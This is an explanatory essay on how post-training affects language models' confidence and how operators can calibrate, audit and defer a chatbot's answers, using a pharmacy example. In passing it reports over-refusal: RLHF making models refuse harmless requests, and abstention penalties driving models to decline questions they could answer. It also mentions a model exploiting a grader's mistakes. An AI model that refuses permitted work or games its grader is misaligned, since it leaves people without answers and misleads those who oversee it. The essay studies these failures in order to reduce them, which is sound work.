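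An operator can use the same number of reviews more efficiently by auditing answers with some confidence scores at a higher rate than others. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) simulates such audits on benchmark questions, grouping the answers by confidence and sampling from each group. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) examines a related task, in which a person can check a model's data labels and replace the wrong ones. Among the simpler rules it tested, those that calibrated the confidence scores first needed fewer audits.

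If the pharmacy audits some groups at higher rates than others, it has to weight the results, so that an error found in a group audited at 2% counts as 50 errors and one found in a group audited at 10% counts as 10. It also has to keep the audit rate above zero for every group, because weighting can't account for errors in answers that had no chance of being reviewed.

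## Training on human ratings and corrections

Developers can also train the model itself on people's judgements, which changes its confidence as well as its answers. Training a model to write answers that people prefer tends to make it overconfident. Training it to imitate corrected answers can keep its confidence closer to its accuracy, but only under some conditions.

### From comparisons to a reward

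A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continue with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices.
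3. The language model writes new answers, and an algorithm adjusts it so that answers with high scores become more likely.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula for training the reward model:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the reward model predicts the rater's choice with 88% probability and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 4 points higher, the probability is 98% and the loss is 0.02. Widening the gap always lowers the loss for that pair, even if the rater found the two answers almost equally good. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, applies the same kind of loss directly to the language model, without a separate reward model.

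Raters often can't check whether an answer is right. Suppose a rater with no pharmacy training compares "Take 250 mg twice a day" with "Probably 250 mg twice a day, but I'm not certain, because it depends on your kidneys". If the rater chooses the first because it is clearer, the model learns to leave out the doubt, whether or not the dose is correct.

### How a mild dislike of hedging grows

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four datasets used to train an open reward model, one of them synthetic. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters disliked hedging but did not favour added certainty. However, leaving out the hedge is enough to make an answer sound certain. In a separate test, 25 participants relied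 on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

The reward model was much more biased against hedged answers than the raters were. Its average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. By the formula above, the gap between plain and hedged answers corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain one. In the datasets, raters preferred hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because the scores came from short answers about capital cities, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also found a mismatch, with preference models disagreeing with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons designed to expose biases.

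Leng and colleagues tested how stated confidence affects the scores that reward models give. They took answers from a reward model benchmark and attached either a high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or a low one (0 to 3). The same answer usually scored better with the high number, even when the benchmark marked it as the worse answer.

Newer reward models still favor answers stated without hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader of a public ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher if it is hedged, but all five scored the plain wrong answer higher. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without new ratings by measuring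 how hedging changed the reward model's activations, then removing that component before computing the score.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plotted GPT-4's probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice test against how often those options were correct. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's were much further off. The model's average score on multiple-choice exams was about the same before and after RLHF, so it had not lost knowledge. OpenAI also reported that RLHF could make its models refuse harmless requests or hedge excessively, and that incomplete instructions to raters could cause unwanted behaviour. The effect of preference training therefore depends partly on what raters are told to look for.

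Leng and colleagues' results from 2024 were less clear than their title suggests. Ordinary RLHF lowered the calibration error of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence in nine of twelve comparisons. On school maths problems solved step by step, for example, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, while the figures imply that average stated confidence stayed at about 0.99, so the error fell only because the model got more problems right. The AUROC after training was 0.52, so a threshold on stated confidence would be almost useless.

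In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used a benchmark's answer key to compare base and post-trained versions of six open models. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised expected calibration error by 0.131. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 0.027. Depending on how the researchers asked, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. An operator can therefore get a better calibrated confidence score by presenting the model's draft as the user's suggestion.

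These comparisons treat post-training as a single step. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured each stage separately for Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked 22,267 factual questions, checked the answers automatically against lists of accepted names, and used average token probability as the confidence score. The table shows coverage and risk at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.95, recalculated from their figures.

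| Stage completed | Coverage | Confident wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 258 | 8% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 24.1% | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 28.5% | 852 | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors rose more than thirteenfold. Confident right answers also nearly quadrupled, so the share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled. That is still a serious problem for an operator who keeps using a threshold they certified on an earlier version of the model.

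Sampling several answers may not solve the problem. In the same study, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on post-trained ones. Repeated sampling reproduced the same false answer for 68.4% of the post-trained models' confident errors. These models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for larger ones. In the ExAUL tests, agreement among samples still helped reduce GPT-5.4's error rate.

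Human raters can't be the only cause of overconfidence. Risk doubled during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and rose again when software checked the answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also found that training on automatically checked maths answers made models more overconfident.

### Why imitation and reward affect confidence differently

Suppose the chatbot sees a group of dosing questions that it can't tell apart. The right answer is 250 mg for 80% of them and 500 mg for the rest. If the model learns by imitating correct answers, its loss is lowest when it gives 250 mg a probability of 0.8, which is perfectly calibrated.

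Now suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If it answers "250 mg" with probability *p*, its average reward is

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

This is highest when *p* is 1, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty about an answer that is wrong one time in five. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, which weakens the push but doesn't reverse it.

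*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO on Qwen3-4B using the same data. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two made calibration worse. The labels were benchmark answers, not human ratings. For DPO, the rejected answers were random wrong labels or empty replies, so the test is weak evidence of how DPO affects calibration when raters choose between two plausible answers.

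The result also seems to conflict with Tülu 3, where supervised fine-tuning doubled the risk. The training examples may explain the difference. Qwen3-4B was trained on benchmark labels, while Tülu 3 was trained on about 940,000 examples of general assistant behaviour. People who know an answer usually write it with certainty, so training on their examples may make a model sound certain even when it lacks the information to answer correctly.

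### Correcting the answers the model doubts

A pharmacy could collect the drafts with the lowest confidence scores, have pharmacists mark or rewrite them, and fine-tune the model on the results. It would then repeat the process with new drafts. Choosing the least certain cases for people to label is called uncertainty sampling, a form of active learning, in which the model's outputs help determine its training examples.

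In the ideal case, this greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose the model has to learn the level of kidney function below which a dose should be halved, and there are 1,000 possible cut-offs. Asking a pharmacist about a patient in the middle of the range rules out half of them. Ten questions, each about the middle of the remaining range, are enough to find the cut-off, whereas most randomly chosen patients would be too far from it to provide much information.

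How much uncertainty sampling saves on free-text answers depends on how well the confidence score predicts errors. If 10% of 10,000 drafts are wrong, but 40% of the 500 with the lowest scores are wrong, reviewing those 500 at $5 each finds about 200 errors for $2,500. Finding as many in a random sample would take about 2,000 reviews and cost $10,000. If the score is no better than chance, uncertainty sampling saves nothing. Even with a good score, many of the 200 errors may be versions of the same mistake, so the model may learn less from them than from 200 different mistakes.

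Uncertainty sampling misses errors the model makes confidently, so random audits are still needed. The drafts it selects also can't serve as a calibration set, because they aren't a random sample.

Correcting a model's uncertain answers may also make it hallucinate more. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on information absent from the original training had this effect, and low-confidence drafts often involve such information. If pharmacists supply 200 missing doses, the model may learn those doses but also learn to make up others. One remedy in the survey is to check which questions the model can answer before fine-tuning and use "I don't know" as the label for the rest.

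The developer also has to decide whether to use each rewritten answer as an example to imitate or as the preferred answer in a pair with the original draft. *Know When You're Wrong* suggests that imitation is safer for calibration, although it did not test expert corrections.

### "I don't know" labels

In R-Tuning, one of the methods in Wen and colleagues' survey, the developer asks the model questions and checks its replies against an answer key. The developer labels the questions the model got right with their correct answers, and the others with an expression of uncertainty, such as "I don't know". The model then trains on both groups. A pharmacist could mark the replies instead of the developer using an answer key.

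Labels like these set an implicit confidence threshold of about 50% for a model that always writes its most probable reply. Suppose the model gets 60% of one type of question right and can't tell which ones. After training, it should give "I don't know" a probability of about 40% on each question of that type, so it will answer all of them and get 40% wrong. A 50% threshold suits cases where a wrong answer is only twice as bad as no answer. An operator who needs more certainty could use the probability of "I don't know" as a confidence signal and set a stricter threshold on it.

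The labels also go out of date, because they describe what one version of the model knew. Suppose the current model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the developer labels the other 400 "I don't know". The next version can answer 130 of those 400 but has lost 30 of the 600. Training it on the old labels would teach it to abstain on 130 questions it could answer and to state 30 answers it no longer knows. Labels can also go out of date within a single training run, since every update changes the model. With an answer key, the developer can regenerate the labels for each version at little cost, but if pharmacists have to judge free-text answers, each new set costs as much as the first.

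### Whether caution carries over to new questions

A model might learn from corrections to recognize when it is likely to be wrong, or it might learn only to answer or decline the corrected questions. The studies that Wen and colleagues review disagree. The R-Tuning paper argues that knowing when to refuse is a general skill that improves with training on several tasks. Another group found that models trained this way struggled to apply the skill in new subject areas, and that the method worked better on some models than on others.

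Two studies in the survey reduced excessive caution with preference pairs that favoured answering when the model knew the answer and refusing when it didn't. Preference training can therefore teach caution if the pairs reward it. One of them also found that LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, caused fewer needless refusals than retraining the whole model.

A pharmacy can test for transfer by keeping some questions out of training, then comparing the model's results on corrected questions, new questions about the same drugs, and questions about other drugs. If the confidence scores get better at separating right from wrong answers only on the corrected questions, the model has probably memorized the corrections. If they also improve on questions about other drugs, it has learned something more general. Accuracy alone can't show this, because a model can learn more doses without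 its confidence scores getting any better at identifying wrong answers.

### Marks, corrections and reasons

A yes-or-no mark is enough for a calibration set, but when an answer about a drug dose is marked wrong, the developer can't tell from the mark whether the error was in the amount, the interval or the warning. A rewritten answer supplies the correction. A stated reason, such as "this dose assumes healthy kidneys", can also help the developer find other answers with the same fault. However, more detailed feedback takes longer to give, and people get tired.

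Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, measured this trade-off with 136 people, whose median age was 20. Each had 30 minutes to check up to 100 descriptions of short video clips, using one of four kinds of feedback. Yes-or-no marks were fastest, followed by selecting the words that were wrong. Correcting those words and writing free text both took much longer.

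Free-text feedback had the highest quality scores at first, but by the last quarter of the session it scored below both selecting and correcting words. Scores for those two methods were steadier. A pharmacy that wants written explanations should therefore keep review sessions short.

Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to train two models to judge whether a description matched its clip:

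| Feedback used | LLaVA-NeXT-Video accuracy | Video-LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words corrected | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Yes-or-no marks took the least effort and provided much of the benefit. But the test set contained only ten clips, and the prompt format included the reviewer's feedback, so the models may have got some answers right by repeating the reviewer's verdict. The experiment also didn't measure confidence or deferral.

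Having another language model expand brief feedback into full sentences did not reliably replace the extra human work. It raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82% when people had already supplied the corrections. When people had only answered yes or no, the expanding model often invented the missing details, and accuracy fell from 65% to 26%.

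## Rewarding a model for declining when unsure

Rewarding only right answers pushes a model to answer with certainty even when it has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. Developers can instead design the reward so that "I don't know" scores better than an answer that is probably wrong.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing a dose correctly then averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. OpenAI proved in a 2025 paper on hallucination that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined graded this way. The tenth uses a language model to rate chat replies, and its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing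 a hallucination. A search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores higher on average when the search finds nothing.

The remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected score for giving it is *q* − *L*(1 − *q*). This is above zero only when

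*q* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

To make a model answer only above a confidence target *t*, the penalty therefore has to be *t*/(1 − *t*):

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

OpenAI's paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3. The scoring rule is Chow's rule with points in place of dollars. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + *L* points, where *L* is the penalty. If a review costs a pharmacy $5 and an error costs it $500, the ratio is 100, which gives a penalty of 99 and a threshold of 0.99.

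Some exams, including India's engineering entrance exam, already deduct points for errors. OpenAI proposes that mainstream benchmarks do the same and state the confidence target in each question. One model can then adapt and do best under every penalty, whereas with a hidden penalty a cautious model scores best at some values and a bold one at others. OpenAI thinks penalties would ideally reflect real harm but considers this impractical for a general benchmark, because harm depends on the application and its users. A pharmacy, for example, would still have to work out the right penalty for its own use.

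### One fixed penalty

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the simplest version as a training reward: +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula above, this sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence.

TruthRL trains models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores each one, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If a group contains a wrong answer and an "I don't know", a right-or-wrong reward scores them equally, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. The TruthRL reward scores "I don't know" higher than the wrong answer, so the model learns to prefer it.

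The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with web pages supplied as evidence. The abstention figures in the first two rows and all the risk figures are calculated from the published rates.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

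TruthRL produced twenty fewer wrong answers and about four fewer right ones per hundred questions than the right-or-wrong reward. On the hardest questions, which almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

The caution also carried over to school maths, which was not part of the training. Wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and the model still answered nearly all the questions. R-Tuning, which trains on "I don't know" labels, made the same model abstain on 91.3% of the questions.

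A risk of 26% is much too high for a pharmacy, and a fixed penalty is hard to adjust. Wei and colleagues retrained the model with abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, which in theory move the threshold to 25% and 75%, but abstention rose only from 15% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues tried the same three rewards on three models and three question sets, and coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations.

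### Putting the target in the prompt

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train one model to follow any target. For each training question, they drew a random target between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and set the matching penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems, and software checked the answers.

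The model abstained about as often at low targets as at high ones. Even at a target of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, it declined too many questions and often got fewer right than a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Wu and colleagues attributed these results to noise from training on so many targets at once.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a specific step in GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four abstentions:

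| Target | Reward for a wrong answer | Group average | Standard deviation | Signal for abstaining | Signal for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 90% | −9 | −4.5 | 4.5 | +1 | −1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference between the penalties, so the model gets the same signal at both targets. This happens in every group with only two different rewards. If all the rewards are equal, the group gives no signal. Only groups that mix right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some information about the target, but these groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 didn't solve the problem.

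RLEC, the method from He and colleagues, leaves out the division. In the example, the signals become ±0.5 at the 50% target and ±4.5 at the 90% target, so the model can learn the difference. But the large penalties on questions with high targets can then dominate training and make it unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question with target *p* by (1 − *p*)^*b*, and raises *b* steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At a 90% target, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9 at the start of training, and these fall to 0.1 and 0.9 by the end. The ratio stays the same, so the expected reward for answering is still positive only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

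Both stages of this schedule matter. With *b* fixed at 0, the model learned early to distinguish targets, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With *b* fixed at 1, the model failed to distinguish them.

He and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks covering maths, science and factual knowledge. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still about nine points short of the 90% target.

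The average hides large differences between benchmarks. On school maths, the model met every target. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy was on average 38 points below the target, which implies that only about 8% of its answers were right. According to He and colleagues, errors on such questions may more often come from missing knowledge, which makes it harder for the model to separate questions it can answer from those it can't. Questions about rare drugs may resemble these obscure questions more than school maths.

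On competition maths, abstention rose steadily as the target increased in steps of one percentage point, and it kept rising up to a target of 95%, which was higher than any used in training. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between versions could be due to chance. An operator would need a calibration set to find out what accuracy a given target produces on its own questions.

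### Why some models stop answering

A penalty for wrong answers can also teach a model to decline everything. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gets 80% of dosing questions right and the penalty is 9. Its average score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers every question and 0 if it declines them all. The best policy is to answer only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. But the model can improve its score quickly by answering all questions less often, including those it would almost certainly get right.

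Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain why a model can then get stuck declining. If *a* is the probability that the model answers, the reward changes its tendency to answer by an amount proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that hardly ever answers therefore gets little training signal to answer more, even if some of its answers would have earned a point.

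The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model may not prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues prove that, for the decision to answer or abstain, the pull back towards the starting model shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1 towards 0, so the collapse would look like steady improvement to anyone watching only the training curve.

They confirmed this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. On 500 questions that the model usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the difficult questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. The penalties on difficult questions had therefore made the model stop answering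 easy ones. All three repetitions gave the same result.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000. Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and they suggest that TruthRL may have avoided the collapse because its training data was not like this. TruthRL's penalty was also only 1, and Llama 3.1 8B already got slightly more CRAG questions right than wrong.

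Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem when answers are rare. If a group has one answer and seven abstentions, the signal for the answer is +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the developer set a 90% target.

### Training a confidence report instead

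Che and colleagues make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. Because the model never abstains in training, it can't learn to abstain on everything. The operator applies a confidence threshold only once the model is in use.

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a method by Damani and colleagues, works this way. As He and colleagues describe it, the model states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and its reward is

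*y* − (*c* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is 2*qc* − *c*², which is highest when *c* equals *q*. With an 80% chance of being right, the model earns 0.64 on average by stating 0.8, but 0.60 by stating 1 and 0.55 by stating 0.5. An honest report earns *q*², so the model also gains by getting more answers right.

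The reward for correctness is essential because a model scored only on calibration could avoid any loss by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. A model that is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence would lose 0.21 points per question. In RLCR, the reward for correctness removes the incentive to give wrong answers, but it provides almost no incentive to improve when accuracy is near zero. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration.

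After their first attempt failed, Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to report its confidence. On a set of very hard maths problems, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.79 for a model trained only for accuracy. It also got slightly more problems right than that model. The skill partly carried over to SimpleQA, although the model had trained only on maths. Its confidence ranked answers there better than the original model's did, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.56. But it got only 6% of the questions right, and its calibration error of 0.46 implies that its confidence averaged about 50%, which is still far too high to read as a probability.

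He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR and with a model trained only for accuracy and given the target in its prompt. They measured how far accuracy fell below the target on average. They also scored the models' responses, giving 1 − *p* for a right answer, −*p* for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining.

| Method | 4B model: shortfall | 4B model: score | 30B model: shortfall | 30B model: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
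| Target in the prompt only | 15.1 points | 0.072 | 13.0 points | 0.088 |
| Confidence report (RLCR) | 15.6 points | 0.173 | 9.2 points | 0.146 |
| Training on stated targets (RLEC) | 11.4 points | 0.153 | 8.3 points | 0.188 |

Stating the target without training the model for it had little effect on how often the model abstained. Similarly, Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to most of the thresholds in its prompt.

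The choice between RLCR and RLEC is less clear. RLCR scored better on the smaller model and RLEC on the larger one, where their risk-coverage curves were similar. RLCR's shortfall on the smaller model is also partly an artefact of the scoring. Judging from the figures, it declined almost everything at the 90% target, and He and colleagues count a set with no answers as 0% accurate.

The practical difference is how finely an operator can set the threshold. The RLCR model reported its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.95 would have the same effect as a threshold of 1. However, a model that reports its confidence gives the operator a score for each answer to check against reviewers' marks, while a model that simply declines does not.

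Developers could also train for selective performance itself, as a 2026 method by Luo and colleagues does. In principle, this only requires ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

A model trained to abstain may have a lower risk because it is better at recognizing its mistakes, or simply because it makes fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing methods at equal coverage. The errors left after training and abstention are

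errors at the start − net errors corrected − wrong answers withheld.

Dividing by the number of questions answered gives the risk. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and two methods each reduce its coverage to 60%:

| | Filter only | Abstention training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at the start | 40 | 40 |
| Net errors corrected | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Errors left | 10 | 6 |
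| Risk | 16.7% | 10% |

Abstention training has the lower risk here only because it gives four more right answers, and it is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern in TruthRL. The original model got about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 85% of those declined when they filtered the original model's answers by semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

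They therefore trained models only for accuracy, then used a separate confidence score to decide which answers to withhold, an approach they call Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). They compared it with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO, which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The table gives the average risk across three open models and three sets of factual questions, with a probe supplying the confidence score. The TruthRL row averages its three versions.

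| Compared with | Abstention training | Filter on the original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |

At equal coverage, TAPS's risk was 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's, 9.4 lower than UCPO's and 1.5 lower than TruthRL's. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on the original model, so training the model to abstain was not worthwhile in those two cases.

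The advantage over TruthRL is weaker evidence for TAPS because it came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS had about 5 points lower risk. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse on average. The stronger argument for TAPS is that the operator can change coverage by moving a threshold, without retraining the model. A filter added to a model that already abstains can only reduce coverage further, because it can't recover an answer the model declined to give.

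With semantic entropy in place of the probe, which saves marking the trained model's answers, TAPS was only 0.2 points better than TruthRL.

### What experts would have to supply

The rewards in these experiments came from answer keys and automatic graders. Wei and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B compare the model's answers with reference answers, and Zhang and colleagues graded answers with Qwen2.5 72B during training and a different model in the final tests. Neither approach would work for medical or legal questions unless experts first wrote reliable reference answers.

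Experts could hardly grade every training answer. He et al. trained on 30,000 questions five times over, with eight answers per question each time, which makes 1.2 million answers to grade. At $5 per review, this would cost $6 million. More realistically, pharmacists or lawyers could grade a few thousand answers, which the developer would use to build and test an automatic grader. The experts would then have to recheck the grader as training progressed, because the model may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

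The higher the target, the more a grader's mistakes matter. Suppose the target is 90% and the grader rejects 10% of correct dosing answers because of their wording. Then even an answer that is certain to be right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the model never gains by answering. If the grader instead accepts half of all wrong doses, answers that are right 80% of the time are marked right 90% of the time, and the model learns to give them.

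When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with fixed rules, the trained model answered only about 3.6% of questions, and the published scores imply that nearly all of those answers were wrong. The rules may have rejected so many correct answers that abstaining became the better choice, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

Experts would also have to rate how serious each error is, because a single penalty treats an incomplete summary of a judgment the same as an invented one. They would need to decide what counts as abstaining, too. The software that He and colleagues used looked for a fixed phrase, but a chatbot might write "ask your pharmacist, though the usual dose is 250 mg", and a patient could easily take that as an answer and act on it.

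None of these rewards accounts for deferral, because "I don't know" earns 0 whether or not anyone could have answered the question. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time earns 0.5 points on average on a deferred question. If the developer deducts 0.2 points for each review, deferring is worth 0.3, and the model should answer only when it is more than 93% sure. If the pharmacist is right only 85% of the time, deferring is worth −0.7, and the model should abstain rather than defer. To train a model this way, the developer would need records of how often pharmacists are right about each type of question.

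## What happens when a person receives the deferred case

Records of how often pharmacists are right are useful even if nobody trains a model on them, because deferring a question replaces the model's chance of error with the pharmacist's.

### Adding the reviewer's errors to the model's

The error rate of the whole system is

total error = coverage × model's risk + (1 − coverage) × reviewer's error rate on deferred cases.

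Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot receives 1,000 questions, and the pharmacy raises the threshold so that it defers 300 of them instead of 100:

| | Defers 100 | Defers 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's wrong answers | 36 of 900 | 14 of 700 |
| Chatbot's risk | 4% | 2% |
| Pharmacists' wrong answers | 20 of 100 | 54 of 300 |
| Total error | 5.6% | 6.8% |

Deferring 200 more questions to the pharmacists halves the chatbot's risk, but patients get 12 more wrong answers, because the pharmacists make 34 mistakes on those questions and the chatbot would have made 22. A pharmacy that tracked only the chatbot's risk would wrongly conclude that the change had worked.

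*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) applies the same formula to contract review. A model misjudged 11.3% of 2,091 statements about nondisclosure agreements. Experts scored only 34.2% on a sample of the statements it got wrong, as marked by the benchmark's labels. If a perfect rule deferred exactly those statements, the pair would score

88.7% × 100% + 11.3% × 34.2% = 92.6%.

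Even perfect deferral would therefore remove only about a third of the errors. The larger gain is in time, since the experts would need about 14 hours for the deferred statements instead of 123 hours for all of them.

### The threshold when reviewers make mistakes

If the reviewer is wrong with probability *h*, deferring costs an extra *Eh* on average. Under Chow's rule, the model should then answer when

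*q* > 1 − *h* − *R*/*E*.

With a $5 review, the thresholds are:

| Reviewer's error rate | Error costs $500 | Error costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 2% | 0.97 | 0.9799 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.8999 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.7999 |

If reviewers make even a few mistakes, their error rate affects the threshold more than the severity of an error does. Sending every question of a dangerous type to a person is therefore safer only if people make fewer or less harmful mistakes on those questions than the model does. The formula assumes that people's mistakes and the model's are equally harmful.

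*h* has to be estimated from the kind of case that the system defers. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied a model that looks for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers had judged about 96% of ordinary images correctly, measured against the consensus of several people. In the experiment, 198 online participants judged 80 images that the model had deferred, and they got 58.4% right when they had no information from the model. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the participants were not the original volunteers and the researchers chose the images so that the model was wrong on half of them.

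People also tended to fail on the same images as the model. When they did not see its prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance.

Suppose a chatbot and a pharmacist each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both would be wrong on only 1% of questions. If they are wrong on the same 10%, no rule for deferring to the pharmacist can remove any of the errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals audit how much clinicians' and models' errors overlap.

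### Whether to show the model's guess

Bondi and colleagues also varied what participants saw. Each person judged 20 images in each of four conditions. The table shows their accuracy. Its bottom row is calculated from the published averages.

| | Told that the model deferred | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Model's guess hidden | 61.9% | 58.4% |
| Model's guess shown | About 59% | About 56% |

Telling people that the model had deferred helped, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. People were less accurate overall when they were shown the model's guess. Among those not told about the deferral, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Correct guesses had a smaller effect because people already agreed with the model on most of the images it got right.

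By these figures, showing the model's guess would help only if the model were right on more than about 63% of the cases it deferred. It was right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred images. A pharmacy whose chatbot defers many correct drafts could therefore benefit from showing them. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their findings hold for other tasks.

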